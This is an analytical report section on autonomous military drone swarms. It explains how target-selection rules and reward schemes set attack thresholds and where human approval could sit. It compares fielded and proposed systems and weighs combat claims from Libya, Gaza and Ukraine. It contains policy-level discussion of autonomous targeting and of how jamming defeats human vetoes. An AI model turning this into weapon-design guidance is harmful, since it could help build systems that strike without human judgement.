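Engineers still use auctions to allocate tasks. Feng (2026), in *Task allocation algorithm for large-scale unmanned aerial vehicle group monitoring*, reported an improved auction method for drones that monitor an area. The method organises the drones into subgroups to save bandwidth and completed its allocation in 3.9 seconds. If an armed group worked at that speed, a person who had to study each plan before it took effect would probably be the slowest part of the process.

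### Rules that can be read and rules that cannot

A designer could replace the single threshold with a quorum, for example by requiring three aircraft to each give the vehicle a match score of at least 0.9. A lawyer can read that rule and find what it leaves unclear, such as whether an hour-old report still counts.

The lawyer should also ask whether the quorum of three is fixed or depends on how many aircraft are in contact. If jamming splits the forty aircraft into small groups, a fixed quorum prevents an isolated pair from approving an attack, so losing communication makes an attack harder to approve. If the rule instead requires a majority of the aircraft in contact, a pair needs only two votes, and an aircraft on its own can approve an attack. The two rules might perform identically in a demonstration with working radios.

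A learned policy may have no such rule to read. A policy turns an aircraft's sensor readings and messages into its next action. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the policy through many simulated missions and adjusts it towards actions that earn more points. The finished policy is often a neural network, a large set of numbers that together determine the output. If one of its outputs is "attack", the program has no line specifying when that output will appear. Reviewers can test the policy and measure which inputs affect it most, but they learn how it behaves only in the situations they try.

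People make their choices when they set the points and design the simulated missions used in training. Suppose designers award 10 points for destroying a launcher and deduct 10 for hitting anything else. If the probability that a vehicle is a launcher is p, attacking it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average. That is above zero whenever p is more than 0.5, so training favours attacks that are only slightly more likely than not to be correct. With a deduction of 90 points, the average becomes 10p − 90(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 0.9. With no deduction, training favours attacking any vehicle that might be a launcher. A reviewer who cannot interpret the policy can still ask for the points table, though training may only roughly produce the behaviour the table rewards.

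Many designs fall between a written rule and a fully learned policy. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review of work that combines animal-inspired rules with reinforcement learning, distinguishes three approaches. In the first, training only tunes the numbers in a rule that people wrote, so the rule remains readable. In the second, training generates the group's behaviour, with the animal rules as a guide. In the third, training assigns changing roles and coordinates several levels of control. A claim that a swarm "uses AI" could refer to any of these, and how much a reviewer can inspect varies widely between them.

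Designers can also put a written rule between a learned policy and the weapon. For example, when the policy's output was an attack, separate software could block it unless there were three independent reports and a valid permission. The conditions for releasing the weapon would then be clear, even though it would still be hard to explain why the policy selected an attack.

### Beihang University's hawks and doves

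Some of the most widely reported work on how a swarm might select targets comes from China. In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* described how engineers at a military-linked university studied the way hawks select prey. They trained defending drones to single out and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, and modelled the attackers' evasion on doves. In a test with five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent in April 2024. BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* identifies the university as Beihang, in Beijing.

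The test was very probably a simulation. The Wall Street Journal introduces the research by explaining that the engineers needed a way to simulate clashes between swarms, and Beihang's related publications also suggest a simulation. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023) sets hawk-like defenders against pigeon-like attackers and uses a mathematical model of an aircraft's movement. Its abstract reports more wins and captures than rival methods but does not mention the 5.3-second test. Beihang's earlier patent filing, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), gives an example with 50 aircraft a side, run in the mathematical software MATLAB on an ordinary computer processor. The filing covers the same idea but may not be the patent in the press report.

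The university's hawk research has included outdoor flights with a method based on hawks, reported by Duan, Huo and Fan (2018) in *Flight Verification of Multiple UAVs Collaborative Air Combat*. Duan is also the first inventor named on the 2021 filing, but the 5.3 seconds is still not a flight result.

The figure of 5.3 seconds means little without knowing how far apart the two sides started, how fast they flew and how far their simulated weapons could reach. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers only 106 metres in that time, so the two sides must have started close together, flown much faster or fired from a distance.

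The selection rule is more informative than the time. "Attack the most vulnerable enemy" determines only which enemy to attack first. Whoever set up the contest had already decided which aircraft were enemies. In the 2021 filing, every aircraft belongs to the red or the blue team, and there are no airliners or ambulances. Among the 2,020 vehicles in the missile-launcher example, a preference for easy targets could be harmful. A lone lorry is usually more vulnerable than a guarded launcher, so it might be attacked first if both were on the target list.

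The 2021 method also chooses tactics with game theory. It lists the payoffs for each combination of red and blue moves, then calculates a mixed strategy, which gives each option a probability. If the software picks a move at random using those probabilities, two identical situations can lead to different attacks. A reviewer who has read the entire rule might then still be unable to predict what the group would do next.

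Chinese researchers have since made larger claims. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reported that a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University claims a 100 per cent kill rate for a swarm that keeps hunting after its radios are jammed and its cameras blinded. This result also came from simulation, and DroneXL advises heavy scepticism. Even if the figure is right, a kill rate covers only the targets destroyed, not anything else the swarm hit.

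The volume of Chinese research is easier to establish than its quality. The Journal counted at least 930 patent filings on swarm intelligence since 2022 from Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and military-oriented universities, and 60 in the United States, ten of them from Chinese entities. *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), a post on the personal blog Brane Space, quotes the passage containing these figures. The numbers show where Chinese institutions are putting effort, but a filing describes a method and does not require a working weapon.

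### Where a person could approve an attack

A decentralised group does not have to be free of human approval. Scharre suggests dividing the work among several controllers, with one watching the condition of the machines, another setting goals and another approving high-risk actions such as the use of force. In an interview, Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he said that he wanted people "at the mission level", with robots carrying out discrete tasks. The two ideas conflict if each strike counts as a discrete task. Designers could require a person's approval at any of the following points, or at several of them:

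- Before launch, a commander can approve the target profile, the area, the time limit and the number of attacks. This needs no radio link and causes no delay during the mission. The cost is that the commander approves only a description of the targets.

- When the group nominates a vehicle, an analyst can look at the images before it goes on the target list. This puts a person at the threshold itself. It requires a link that can carry images, and it takes time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour travels two kilometres during a three-minute check. Under jamming, the list stays empty.

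- Once the auction has finished, an operator can approve the plan, including which aircraft will attack and from which direction. This could catch a double attack or a flight path over a school. However, new bids may change the plan while the operator is reading it. The designers must then either freeze the plan, which makes the group slower to adapt, or ask for approval again.

- Just before release, an operator can approve the individual strike with the latest view of the target and its surroundings. No earlier approval rests on better information. The aircraft has to keep a working link close to the enemy, where jamming is often strongest, and may have to circle while it waits, using fuel and risking being shot down.

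- During the mission, a supervisor can hold a veto. This is faster than approving each strike, but jamming removes it. Designers can instead use a permission that expires every few minutes unless the supervisor renews it. An enemy can then stop the attacks by jamming the renewal.

- A crew in a nearby aircraft can give approval over a short-range link when the base is out of contact. This fits a hierarchy, with the crew in the position of a squad controller. It puts people back in danger, and shooting down their aircraft ends the group's ability to attack.

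- After the first strike, an operator can decide whether a second aircraft should attack the same vehicle. This gives rescuers some protection and limits repeated mistakes. It comes too late for anyone whom the first strike hit, and a damaged launcher may get away or fire while the group waits.

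## Sorting proposals from working systems: fighters, carriers, transports and vessels

Articles about military swarms often group together machines as different as jets that an air force has ordered, small drones that flew together in one trial, and ships that exist only in a spending plan. A reader has to separate them to judge how close armed forces are to something like the forty aircraft.

### Four questions for any system

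The same four questions work for an aircraft, a boat or an underwater vehicle:

1. Is it a proposal, a demonstration or in service?
2. Which steps of an attack are automatic?
3. Do the machines coordinate without a central controller?
4. Did the designers take anything from animals beyond a name?

A proposal may have a budget and an official name, but nobody has yet made it work. A demonstrated system has worked, usually on a test range with engineers standing by. A system is in service when ordinary units have it and may use it. These categories apply to individual functions rather than whole machines. A drone can be in service as a camera carrier while its ability to coordinate with other drones is still a proposal, and manufacturers have an interest in letting people assume that the coordination is in service too.

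This section uses the first section's list of attack steps: search, detect, identify, select, engage and assess. Navigation isn't one of them, so an aircraft that takes off and lands by itself might not automate any part of an attack.

The quickest test of decentralised control is to ask what happens when the ground station or the lead machine is lost. If the group carries on with its task, its coordination is decentralised. Machines that circle, land or go home were relying on central control.

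Designers can borrow a name, a body design or a coordination rule from animals. A robot with a tail fin like a tuna's may swim more quietly, but the fin does not affect what the robot attacks. Of the three, only the coordination rule raises the prediction problems described in the earlier sections.

### Uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters, carry extra missiles and sensors, and take on some of the risks pilots now face. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026 and dropped the prototype prefix Y from their designations, though many reports still use it.

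*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that both jets have now fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November. Both were due to fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December. In June the Air Force wanted more than 150 of them by the end of the decade. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September the goal had grown to at least 500 by 2032. So in late 2026 the two jets are in production but still being tested and not yet in service.

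A Vengeance crashed in testing in April 2026 because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu*. Flights resumed in May. The error did not involve targeting, but it concerned the aircraft itself, which is much easier to measure than an unfamiliar lorry.

Accounts of the July shot differ on how much the software did. 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026) gives Anduril's version, in which the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* says an onboard computer sought out the target, locked on to it and worked out an intercept course, and that the only human contribution was the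 order to fire.

Anduril's version is safer to rely on. The target was digital, so sensors had no real aircraft to find. If the software did search, it searched simulated data, and a track fed into a computer has already been detected and probably identified. The shot is good evidence that the aircraft can carry out an order to fire, but not that it can tell an enemy jet from an airliner.

The Air Force's release on the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon remains exclusively with a human operator. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can execute the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the parameters describe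 one target that the pilot has chosen. They would conflict if the parameters became a type of aircraft, an area and a time limit, because the pilot would then be approving a description, like the commander of the forty aircraft. A reviewer should ask for the list of parameters and the widest value each can take.

The jets are not yet a swarm either. Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor* reports that an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight in early October 2026, the first time a fighter pilot had done this with one of the two production types. Il Giornale's *Un drone da combattimento controllato da un caccia F-22* describes the pilot giving high-level tactical instructions to a single drone, whose software carried them out in simulated combat. The eventual aim is for one fighter to coordinate several drones, which Il Giornale suggests may need a second crew member to share the work. One pilot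 directing one aircraft is centralised control with a very small group. The word "wingman" comes from human pilots, and these accounts describe a drone following orders, with no flocking rule or quorum.

New software could change that on the same airframe. Military Times reports that six companies are competing to supply the software that flies the missions, and that the Air Force will name one main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force can license software from any of the six over six years, and it owns a common architecture that lets programs move between aircraft. An aircraft reviewed in 2027 may therefore coordinate quite differently in 2029, so any classification of a CCA needs to state the software version and the date.

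Two other countries fired missiles before the United States did. Turkey's Kizilelma launched a Gökdoğan in late November 2025, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 on 9 December, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026). The Australian test was harder than the American ones in one respect, because it had a real target. By Boeing's account, a crewed fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. The Ghost Bat moved itself into position and fired. People in crewed aircraft therefore kept the steps that matter most here. The three aircraft, each of a different type, cooperated without forming a swarm, and only the Ghost Bat's name comes from an animal.

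### Aircraft that release drones

In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 fighters dropped 103 Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Each drone weighed 290 grams, had a wingspan of 30 centimetres and could fly for about 20 minutes. The Pentagon said the drones had no leader, shared decisions, adjusted when others joined or dropped out, and judged together when a task was finished.

Of the well-known military trials, the Perdix trial comes closest to a swarm in the strict sense. According to RUSI, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, but the drones could do little computing on board. That year the chip company Nvidia released a small, powerful processor that removed much of this limit, and Perdix used it.

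Perdix was also unarmed. Its drones flew in formation and gathered at set points, so the test automated no part of an attack. At its top speed of 113 kilometres per hour, a drone would cover at most 38 kilometres before its battery ran out. The Pentagon compared the group to swarms in nature, which is a claim about how the drones coordinated, though it published no equations that would let others check which rules they followed. A decade later, Perdix is still a demonstration, but it proved that a fighter can release a leaderless group at speed and that the group will form up.

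DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, worked on the opposite problem of getting drones back. Under its Gremlins programme, a C-130 transport would release several X-61A drones and later catch them in mid-air with a towed docking device. DARPA wanted to recover four in half an hour. The first X-61A to fly was lost in 2019 when its main parachute failed, and in 2020 the team tried nine times to catch a drone and missed each time. It caught one in October 2021 and had it flying again within a day, but lost another in the same series of flights. The programme ended without an aircraft entering service. It made progress on recovery, but almost none of its published results concern how a group of X-61As would find or choose anything.

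China's Jiu Tian, an uncrewed jet, is much larger, with a wingspan of 25 metres and a payload of six tonnes. Chinese state media reported its first flight in December 2025. Press reports often call it a drone mothership that can release a hundred small drones. If a hundred drones took up the whole payload, each could weigh 60 kilograms including its share of the launching gear, roughly two hundred times as much as a Perdix and enough for a useful warhead.

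A carrier's first flight shows only that the aircraft can fly. Releasing drones and having them coordinate after release would each require a separate demonstration. The label "mothership" does not distinguish between these abilities. A hundred drones that leave the same aircraft with a hundred preset targets are a salvo, and a reviewer would judge them much like cruise missiles.

RUSI describes smaller versions of the same idea. An uncrewed ground vehicle launched 20 drones in a US mine-clearing project, and uncrewed boats have launched small drones in the war in Ukraine.

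### Ships that launch drones

Turkey commissioned the TCG *Anadolu*, an amphibious assault ship, in 2023. Turkey had planned to fly F-35 jets from the deck, but the United States had removed it from the F-35 programme, so the ship became a base for drones. In November 2024 a Bayraktar TB3, an armed drone with folding wings, took off from and landed on the ship. The ship is in service as a drone carrier, but crews operate the TB3s individually rather than as a swarm.

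China has gone further in building ships to carry drones. Its Type 076 assault ship *Sichuan*, which began sea trials in November 2025, has an electromagnetic catapult that can launch larger uncrewed aircraft. A smaller vessel, the *Zhu Hai Yun*, can sail without a crew and carries aerial, surface and underwater drones. Its builders present it as an ocean research ship, but outside analysts have pointed out that the same equipment would suit a navy.

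A launching ship mostly helps put more machines in the air, closer to their targets and for longer. Whether the machines act as a group depends on the software they carry, which a reviewer can't infer from the ship's design.

### Transports and the goose's trick

Uncrewed transports already work. From 2011 to 2014, US Marines in Afghanistan used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry about 2,000 tonnes of cargo. The Marine Corps has since begun to issue the TRV-150, a drone that carries up to 68 kilograms, has a range of about 14 kilometres and flies to points set by its operator. These aircraft each fly their own route, and they automate navigation and delivery but no part of an attack.

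Formation flight is where birds are relevant to transport aircraft. A wing produces lift by pushing air down, and at each wingtip some air curls round from below and forms a vortex, a long spiral that trails behind. Just outside the tip, this air is rising. A goose that places one wing there gets some of its lift without effort, which is one explanation for the V shape of a migrating flock. When researchers fitted pelicans with heart-rate monitors, the birds' hearts beat 11 to 14 per cent more slowly in formation than alone.

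Engineers have measured the effect on aircraft too. In NASA flights with two F/A-18s, the following aircraft used about 14 per cent less fuel on a simulated cruise, and the saving reached 18 per cent at the best position. The US Air Force later tried it with C-17 transports flying much further apart, and the follower saved roughly 7 to 10 per cent. In 2021 Airbus flew two A350 airliners from Toulouse to Montreal about three kilometres apart and reported that this avoided more than six tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of jet fuel produces about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the flight saved a little under two tonnes of fuel.

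The leader saves no fuel, so if the follower burns 8 per cent less, the pair burns 4 per cent less, and three aircraft in a line burn a little over 5 per cent less in total. Young ibises have been seen taking turns at the front, which shares the effort, but two transports with the same owner do not need to.

The aircraft copy the aerodynamics of geese but not the way a flock controls itself. In the C-17 tests, the following aircraft's autopilot held its position relative to the aircraft ahead while a crew monitored it, so the pair formed a simple hierarchy of leader and follower. No military transport is known to fly under collective control, and it is hard to see why one would need to, since someone chooses the cargo's destination before take-off.

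The boundary between transports and carriers is less firm. In the US Air Force's Rapid Dragon tests of 2021, crews dropped pallets of cruise missiles from ordinary cargo aircraft. An uncrewed transport carrying a pallet of drones that could coordinate would become a carrier without looking any different, so it should be classified by its load.

### Boats

In August 2014, the US Navy's Office of Naval Research used as many as 13 small boats to escort a larger ship on the James River in Virginia. Some ran autonomously and others by remote control. When a suspicious vessel approached, several boats broke away to surround it while the rest stayed with the ship. Engineers had fitted existing patrol boats with a kit called CARACaS, whose software grew out of NASA's work on Mars rovers. The Navy said a person would have to approve any use of weapons.

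A second trial, in 2016, is more useful to a reviewer. Four boats patrolled an area of the Chesapeake Bay, and when an unknown vessel entered it, they chose one of their number to investigate. That boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious and reported this to the others, which could help to follow it. Search, detection, rough identification and the choice of which boat responded were therefore all automatic. The escort in the first trial resembles a pack surrounding its prey, but this may be because of the task, since anyone using several boats to stop another will tend to surround it.

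The Navy did not turn either trial into a fleet of armed swarm boats, and recent attempts to buy uncrewed boats in large numbers have sometimes gone badly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled during a test off California, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea.

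Reuters didn't report how many hours the boats ran without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the two accidents. They still suggest that the software is immature. Reynolds gave priority to avoiding collisions in his simulated flocks, and a stationary boat from one's own side is about the easiest obstacle to avoid. It would be odd to trust the same generation of software with the harder task of deciding which boats are hostile.

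Britain is already fielding some uncrewed boats. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) includes fast autonomous boats in £120 million of equipment for a multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz, where they are to "sense, track, identify, and defeat potential threats". These four tasks cover most of an attack, but the phrase doesn't specify which of them the boats perform on their own, and that determines whether they are surveillance boats or autonomous weapons.

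### Underwater vehicles

Fish-shaped robots are fairly common. In 2014 the US Navy tested GhostSwimmer, a machine about a metre and a half long that swims by swinging its tail, like a tuna. It could follow a programmed course or take orders from a laptop through a cable. A fish-like robot is quieter than one with a propeller and looks less suspicious, which helps when inspecting a harbour. GhostSwimmer swims alone, and its task does not include attacking. DARPA's Manta Ray, a large vehicle tested at sea in 2024, resembles a ray in little more than its name and rough outline, since it glides by changing its buoyancy.

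A group of robots built at Harvard is more interesting here, because its coordination is decentralised and really does come from fish. Florian Berlinger and his colleagues reported in 2021 that seven small robot fish had coordinated in a tank with no radio and no central controller. Each carried cameras and blue lights, and estimated where its neighbours were from the lights it could see. The group gathered, spread out, swam in a circle and searched for a red light by following simple rules about moving towards or away from neighbours. When one robot found the red light, it flashed its own lights and the others came. However, this was a laboratory demonstration in clear, still water.

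The researchers used light because communication underwater is so poor. Salt water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves. The strength of a radio signal falls to about 37 per cent over a distance called the skin depth, which in ordinary seawater is roughly

δ ≈ 250 / √f metres

where f is the frequency in hertz. At one megahertz, the skin depth is 25 centimetres. After two and a half metres the signal has gone through ten skin depths and is about 22,000 times weaker. Navies reach submerged submarines at frequencies near 10,000 hertz, where the skin depth is 2.5 metres, but this takes enormous transmitters on land and carries very little data.

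Sound travels much further, at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes two seconds to cover three kilometres. That delay does little harm to flocking, because a vehicle moving at two metres per second covers only four metres in that time, and its neighbours can allow for this.

The shortage of capacity is more serious. In good conditions, an underwater modem might send 5,000 bits per second over a few kilometres. At that rate, a small sonar image of 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits) takes 160 seconds to send, or almost 27 minutes if ten vehicles share the channel equally. A nomination containing a position, speed, type and match score might fit into 200 bits, which a vehicle could send in less than half a second even with a tenth of the channel.

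The group can therefore transmit its software's conclusions, but rarely the evidence for them. An officer on a distant ship could receive "submarine, 0.9" within seconds and have nothing to check it against. He could give formal approval, but he would know little beyond the software's conclusion. The group also has a reason to stay silent, because an enemy can hear its transmissions.

This is why designers have more reason to pursue autonomy at sea than in the air. In the example of the forty aircraft, the enemy has to jam the link, but underwater the link is weak even without jamming. A weak link only forces a vehicle to navigate and search by itself, however. It can still surface to send its images by satellite, at the risk of being seen, or record what it finds and bring it home. Only a mission that requires an attack while submerged needs an automatic decision to attack, and mines have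 attacked automatically for more than a century without any coordination.

### The British swarm plans

The UK Ministry of Defence intends to spend more than £5 billion on autonomous systems over four years. Swarms appear in two items. One is £50 million for "air launched effects", which are novel payloads, such as swarms of small drones, that crewed or uncrewed aircraft can release. The other is Taskforce RAID, a unit set up in June 2026 to bring AI into use quickly. It has £100 million for four subjects, including AI-enabled swarms, and will work in sprints of six to nine months.

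The plan doesn't specify how its funding is split between the four subjects. An equal share would give swarms £25 million, or about £6 million a year, out of a defence budget of £298 billion over the period. That would be enough for experiments. The plan also doesn't specify how the machines would coordinate, and RUSI expects the near-term gains to come from software that lets one operator run many machines. A British "swarm" in 2028 could easily be one sergeant controlling thirty drones from a tablet, which would be useful to the army without changing the person's role.

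The larger sums go to machines that have some autonomy but are not swarms. A British CCA programme is to begin with £300 million. The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* sets out plans for a demonstrator to fly by 2030 and, under Project NYX, for up to 24 armed drones to fly with the army's Apache helicopters by the same year. It also plans for StormShroud, an electronic warfare drone, to enter service in 2026. In a separate announcement, the UK government commits £12 million to a "collaborative" drone that other aircraft would launch against airborne threats.

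At sea, the UK Ministry of Defence plans a Hybrid Navy with uncrewed missile vessels (Type 91) and radar vessels (Type 94). At least six crewed warships, the Common Combat Vessels, would accompany them, each acting as the "central brain, connecting and controlling the uncrewed elements". The design is centralised, and the decision to fire should rest with the crewed ship. A reviewer would want to know what a Type 91 does if an enemy sinks or jams that ship. The ministry wants a prototype by 2030 and the complete air defence system from the early 2030s.

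TWZ's *UK sacrifices its future destroyer as part of massive bet on drones* describes some of these projects as very high-risk because they are early in development. A successor government may also change the plan, which the UK Ministry of Defence now lists as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. Until the first annual progress report, due by July 2027, almost everything in the plan is best treated as a funded proposal.

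### Eleven systems compared

None of the systems in the table is at once armed, decentralised and in service. The decentralised ones are unarmed or experimental, and the armed ones need a person's order or have yet to be built. The table covers only what governments, companies and researchers have disclosed, because armed forces keep some work secret, and the British plan openly omits the most sensitive capabilities.

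| System | Status in late 2026 | Automatic attack steps | Decentralised? | Taken from animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-42A and FQ-44A (US) | In production, still in testing | Carrying out the shot after an operator's order | No | Nothing |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | Demonstrated with a live missile in 2025 | Positioning and firing after authorisation | No | Name |
| Perdix (US) | Demonstrated in 2016 | None, unarmed | Yes, by the Pentagon's account | Coordination, though the rules are unpublished |
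| X-61A Gremlins (US) | Demonstrated in 2021, programme ended | None demonstrated | Not demonstrated | Nothing |
| Jiu Tian (China) | First flight in 2025; drone release is a separate claim | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nothing known |
| TRV-150 cargo drone (US) | In service | None, unarmed | No | Nothing |
| C-17 formation flight (US) | Demonstrated | None | No, a follower tracks a leader | Aerodynamics of bird formations |
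| CARACaS patrol boats (US) | Demonstrated in 2014 and 2016 | Search, detection and rough identification | Partly | Little beyond the word "swarm" |
| GhostSwimmer (US) | Demonstrated in 2014 | None, unarmed | No, it swims alone | Body and swimming motion |
| Harvard robot fish | Laboratory demonstration in 2021 | None, unarmed | Yes | Coordination rules and body |
| Type 91 missile vessel (UK) | Proposal, prototype planned by 2030 | Not specified | No, a crewed ship controls it | Nothing |

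## Checking what has happened in combat

The press has reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon several times, in Libya and then in Ukraine. A reviewer could learn from a real case how such weapons behave outside a test range, but most of these reports rest on less evidence than their headlines suggest.

Judging a report of combat use starts with who makes the claim, how they could know, and what evidence there is, such as video, wreckage or software. The next questions are which steps of the attack ran without a person and whether the machines coordinated. A report can have strong evidence on one of these points and none on another.

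The word "autonomous" also needs careful reading. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, found that Ukrainian forces often use it for any uncrewed machine. In December 2024, they attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. The study describes this as the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines remotely.

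### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish company STM, that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. In the spring of 2020, Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government drove back the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating forces. It added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator.

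The panel's job was to trace arms, so it had good reason to say that the weapon was in Libya. Its evidence on autonomy is much weaker. "Remotely engaged" suggests that somebody was operating the drones, and the sentence on programming describes what the weapon could do, not a particular attack. The panel gave no date, place or casualty for an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target.

A drone can also attack without a data connection in two ways. An operator may choose a vehicle on the screen and lose the link during the dive, or the drone may search for a target alone from the start. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests the second, but the panel published no flight record that would show which happened. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. His denial doesn't settle the question either,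 because he had a reputation to protect and STM had advertised the drone's machine learning.

The case supports only the conclusion that a weapon which may have had an autonomous mode was used in a battle. The panel did not say that the drones coordinated with each other.

### Israel's drone swarm in Gaza

In the summer of 2021, the press reported that Israel had used a swarm of small drones during the eleven-day war in Gaza that May. According to Israeli media, a company of paratroopers used it in more than thirty operations. The drones reportedly located fighters and rocket launchers several kilometres away, and mortars and other weapons then struck them.

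The claim here is about coordination, and the drones' autonomy is doubtful. If a mortar crew fired at a position that the drones had found, people still engaged the target and probably selected it too. Only the search, detection and perhaps identification would then have been automatic.

Even the drones' coordination is hard to check. The information came from the Israeli military or from journalists who work under its censorship, and Israel has not published flight data or explained the control software. One operator's computer could have given each drone its own area to search, or the drones could have divided the area among themselves.

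### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

Swarmer is a Ukrainian company whose software lets several drones carry out one attack together. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit typically used it with one drone that scouts and two that carry small bombs. An officer sets the target. The drones then work out when and in which order to strike, while a person makes the final decision on whether to attack. The unit said it had used the software more than a hundred times, with at most eight drones.

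These claims come from the company and its customer, who both benefit from a favorable account. But the claims are specific and fairly modest, and they describe repeated use by an ordinary unit. Of all the combat cases, this one gives the best evidence that drones coordinated during attacks.

By the test in the first section, the system is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target. A reviewer should still ask how precisely that person picks it. An officer who marks 300 metres of trench, rather than one bunker, leaves the drones to decide part of what the bombs will hit. Timing also matters, because if the drones wait two minutes for a better approach, someone may have walked into the area since the officer last looked.

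Three drones are weak evidence about forty, because a swarm's behaviour can change with its size.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, published on 10 June 2026, attributes the claim in its title to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

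Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, describes how ten quadcopters were sent to search a defined stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and destroy whatever their recognition software picked out, in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. The operators received no video and could not intervene. Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's summary of what they found as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

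No video of the attack exists, and Kokhanovskyy did not see it. According to *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian unit ran the test without him. The evidence therefore passed from the piloted drones to their operators, then to Kokhanovskyy, and then to the press.

The inspection could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but it could not by itself establish that the test drones were responsible, because artillery and piloted drones were killing people along the same front. Pictures of the same ground taken just before the test would make it much easier to link the damage to the test drones. An inspection also could not reliably count the people the drones had missed. Kokhanovskyy said everything the drones saw would be killed, yet ten drones reportedly destroyed one truck and killed a few men. The other drones may have found nothing, crashed, or hit targets somebody else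 had already hit.

The date of the test is also uncertain. Главком places it two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by the middle of 2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar.

The claim is still plausible. CSIS describes recognition software that was already finding targets from about a kilometre away, and a drone could combine it with automatic navigation. It would also be odd for Kokhanovskyy to invent a story about something his government forbids. But he makes drones for a living, so the story is good publicity for him.

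Retelling has made the evidence look stronger than it is, because the reports rely on a single source. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) is more careful and points out that the claim comes from one man and that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

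### What Ukraine says officially

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the press event said a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target, although AI may do much of the earlier work. They also said the government was discussing looser rules with manufacturers. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that military officials did not answer questions about the test and that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated it.

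Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. He could describe his own regiment's practice but could not rule out an experiment by someone else, though journalists can easily mistake his statement for a denial.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the country had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea, which makes the official position harder to accept. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* reports that the targets were fuel depots and military equipment and that, according to Fedorov, no civilians were hurt. The ban may exempt tests, or it may cover only attacks on people, as Tom's Hardware describes it.

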